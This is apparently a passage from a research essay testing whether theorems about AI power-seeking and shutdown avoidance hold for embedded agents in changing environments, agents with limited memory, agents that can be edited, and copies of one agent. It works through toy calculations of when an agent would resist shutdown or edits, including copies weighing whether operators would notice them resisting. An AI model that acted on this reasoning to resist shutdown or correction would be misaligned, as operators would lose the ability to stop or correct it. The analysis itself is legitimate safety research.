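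An option that is useful only under the present rules loses its value when the rules next change, on average 1,000 steps from now. About 91% of the agent's discounted future comes before that change at γ = 0.99, but only about 9% at γ = 0.9999. Far-sighted agents, for which the shutdown results are strongest, therefore have the least reason to accumulate such options. They still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because only a running agent can acquire the options that replace the old ones.

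An environment that switches randomly between sets of rules doesn't need a new theorem. The hidden state of a POMDP can include the set of rules in force, which makes the switching part of the POMDP's fixed transition function. A theorem about a changing environment has to assume that the changes follow a fixed law of this kind, with finitely many sets of rules.

Nobody knows such a law for the internet. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, classify changing environments by which parts change and what drives the change. On the internet, agents themselves drive some of it. For example, a site may put up a barrier because too many agents were using it, so the result of one agent's plan depends on what the others planned. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the MDP formalism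 and the focus on optimal policies are both at odds with continual learning. The power-seeking theorems rely on both. The conversions above show that an MDP can represent more kinds of change than this criticism might suggest, but only when someone can specify the changes in advance.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

The proofs rearrange rewards among a fixed list of states. Suppose the web agent can shut down or settle on one of nine online services. Under average reward, shutdown is strictly best in at most a tenth of any orbit. If ten new services then launch, the limit falls to a twentieth. Each figure is correct for its own date, but the goals counted at the first date assign no rewards to the new services, so no orbit covers both dates. The theorem therefore does not establish whether an agent should stay on for the sake of services that do not exist yet.

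*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines this kind of growth. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. As *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) explains, novelty means that if the observer stops learning, there will always be later products that are harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions. A television that jumps between unrelated channels can be novel but not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

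An outcome can be hard to predict, however, even when it belongs to a set of possibilities fixed in advance. Abel and colleagues allow an environment's behaviour to depend on its entire history, but they fix the sets of possible actions and observations in advance. A language-model agent fits this description because it reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and these include the text of any future web page of that length. With a time limit, the number of possible reading histories is finite, so the lottery version of the theorems applies to goals over those histories.

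This keeps the theorem valid but makes it much less informative. Few goals give a separate value to every possible text. As with Turner's screen of pixels, such goals inflate the ratio without giving the agent any more control.

We can instead leave the new outcomes unlisted and model how much the agent expects to value them. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and shutdown has utility s. If the agent stays on, it will meet k new outcomes, learn its utility for each, and choose the best. If it expects these utilities to be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is worth k/(k + 1), the average of the largest of k draws. With nine new outcomes, it stays on unless s is above 0.9. If it expects them to be uniform between 0 and 0.5, staying on is worth 0.45, and it shuts down whenever s is above that. The result depends on the agent's expectations about new outcomes, and rearranging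 the values of known outcomes does not determine those expectations.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's goal will apply to the new outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses "ontological crises", in which the things a goal refers to are missing from a better model of the world. Suppose the web agent's goal is to increase visits to the company's home page, and customers start using software to read the page for them. The goal doesn't specify whether the software's readings count as visits, so the agent lacks the utilities it needs to compare its options.

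Many goals avoid this problem because they concern something that every outcome has, such as profit. A goal like this also gives the theorem a fixed list again. If profit falls into one of ten brackets, we can rearrange values among those brackets however many services exist. Growth then matters only while it lets the agent reach more brackets or reach them more easily. An agent that can already reach any bracket with certainty gains nothing from more services. For growth to keep adding to the value of staying on, the number of outcomes distinguished under the goal would also have to keep growing.

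The agent's incentives also depend on who creates the new outcomes. Thorstad reports an argument by Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. If people create most of the new services, an agent that wants more services to choose from has a reason to leave those people free to work. The agent loses that reason if it expects them to create mostly obstacles.

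### Agents smaller than their world

An agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent cannot store how the whole world works, so it must keep choosing what to remember and what to forget. The same work describes an opposing view, that larger models tend to converge on one accurate representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds might act well in the real one without learning more.

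Turner and colleagues' proofs let the agent use any rule that assigns an action to each state, but a small agent has fewer rules to choose from. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that is itself a pattern inside a larger computation, like a machine built in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. If such an agent interacts with its surroundings only through its inputs and outputs, it faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. Its memory is finite, so it cannot produce some behaviours. For example, a deterministic machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so it cannot keep counting forever.

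Limiting the agent's memory does ensure that every goal has a best machine, even where no unrestricted policy would be best, because with finitely many inputs and outputs there are only finitely many machines of a given size. The swap argument then works if the machines that stay on include copies of what the other machines can do.

Having many options may mean little to an agent with limited memory, because it may almost never use most of them. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a decision-maker with limited memory as the number of possible states of the world grows. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the loss from having limited memory shrinks to zero. If it grows no faster, then under any method of updating, the decision-maker in the long run almost never takes most of the available actions, and in effect ignores almost all the possible states.

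A small agent has more reason to want memory and computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour easier to predict. They prove that an agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and conclude that an agent with this goal can always use more capacity. The result covers only this goal, and the power-seeking theorems cannot extend it to most goals because thinking takes no time or resources in their model. An agent that already has the optimal policy does not need a faster computer to find it.

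### Agents that their environment can alter

The MDP also treats the agent as indestructible. The agent may enter a shutdown state, but its set of actions and its policy never change. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a model in which the agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets. In the full version of the model, the environment also carries out all the agent's computations.

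For the web agent, this could mean that somebody edits its instructions or installs an update. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that an edit gives it an unrelated goal. At γ = 0.99, the agent then pursues its present goal for only about half of its discounted future. A visit distribution that assumes the agent will follow one policy to the end may therefore be wrong about which states it visits.

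The argument for resisting shutdown extends to resisting edits if the unaltered agent could do everything the altered one would do and nobody reacts to the difference. Staying unaltered then offers every lottery that the edit offers, so Tarsney's inclusion result applies. But an update may also make the agent more capable, for example through the new sensors or more efficient code that Orseau and Ring mention. An agent without these cannot imitate one that has them, so inclusion fails, and accepting the update is better under some goals even if it might change the goal.

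An agent that relies on its future versions can also keep its options open for too long. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, simple ways of doing this allow an agent to put off an important task forever, because each version can leave it to the next.

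Orseau and Ring also show that no agent of this kind does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. A website that blocks one company's software comes close to this. The power-seeking theorems take the best policy for one given environment, so this result does not contradict them. But it means that rewards can depend on which program is acting as well as on where it goes, in which case swapping places alone may not preserve an option's value.

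### What an embedded agent chooses between

The theorems identify the best action by comparing what would follow from each one. This comparison is harder to define for an agent that treats its own decision as a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice leads to, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. With enough time to search, it takes the $5, because it can prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent does not take the $10. Löb's theorem ensures that the agent can find this proof, even though it looks circular.

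If we replace the $5 with accepting shutdown and the $10 with resisting it, the agent accepts shutdown even though resisting would better serve its goal. An outside observer avoids this problem by asking what would happen if the machine gave a different output, so the counts over reward functions can still identify the action that would serve the agent's goal. But they predict the agent's behaviour only if the agent can reason soundly about actions it will not take.

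Predicting the world is also harder for such an agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. They study a version that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. In their simplest environment, the agent observes only a reward, which repeats its latest action. Even so, they prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability this version assigns to the whole series of rewards tends towards zero. They do not know whether it would ever choose such actions. Adjusting its probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

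AIXI-like agents also require far more computation than the worlds they model. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent inside the world may be unable to store even one accurate hypothesis about it. If none of its hypotheses is true, its beliefs can oscillate forever, and its behaviour is not guaranteed to approach the best available.

### Agents with copies

A company can run many instances of one language model at once, so the web agent may operate alongside near-copies of itself. An MDP represents these copies as part of the dynamics, with fixed probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake when agents resemble each other, because an agent's own choice is evidence about what the others will choose. The paper's agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and evaluate actions as evidential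 decision theory does.

Suppose several copies of an agent can each resist shutdown or comply. A copy that resists succeeds 90% of the time if the others comply, but only 20% of the time if they all resist, because the operators then notice. Success is worth 1, failure 0 and compliance 0.5. A copy will therefore resist if it takes the others' compliance as given, but comply if it expects them to choose as it does. Its goal and options are the same in both cases, so a theorem that covers copies would have to specify how agents evaluate their actions.

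Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge on the truth even when the environment keeps changing and is not Markov, provided that the agents initially gave the truth some probability. The result addresses both change and copies of the agent, but a small agent may not be able to meet the condition.

Copies also make it unclear what counts as shutdown. Orseau and Ring observe that what it means for an agent to live or die depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. Suppose a company stops one instance and, in 99% of cases, immediately starts another with the same program, goal and access. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the first instance's accepting shutdown lowers expected utility by at most 0.01 for any goal about the outside world. Permanently stopping every instance is much closer to the terminal state in the theorems, so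 the argument for resistance is stronger.

### Counting programs instead of policies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a power-seeking theorem for environments that gain new outcomes or for agents that their environment can alter. Wyeth and Hutter's results are about prediction, and Meulemans and colleagues' results are about how learning agents settle into stable patterns of behaviour.

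Orseau and Ring's framework suggests one way to state such a theorem. In their model, whoever writes the agent's initial program makes the only choice, and the environment computes everything afterwards. They define the best agent as the best initial program up to a certain length. There are finitely many such programs, so a best one exists for every goal. The model doesn't require a fixed set of actions or a policy that the agent keeps following.

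We can then use the swap argument to compare programs that keep running with programs that do not. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate programs in a deterministic world, 990 stop at once and leave the world in the same final state, while the other ten keep running and each lead to a different final state. If goals assign independent utilities to the final states, a program that keeps running is best with probability 10/11, or about 91%. If goals instead assign a separate utility to each complete history, including the program's own text, there are 1,000 histories, and a program that keeps running is best with probability 1%. The initial program has the same effect here as the unread log of past actions.

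A theorem of this kind would therefore need a fixed list of the outcomes that goals distinguish, and it would need to specify which outcome, or which lottery over outcomes, each program leads to. For a web agent with a narrow task, the list may be short. Working out the outcome of each program is much harder, because it depends on how websites, other agents and the people running them respond. The theorem would also describe whoever selects the program, and a company that wants an agent it can switch off can select one that stops when told.
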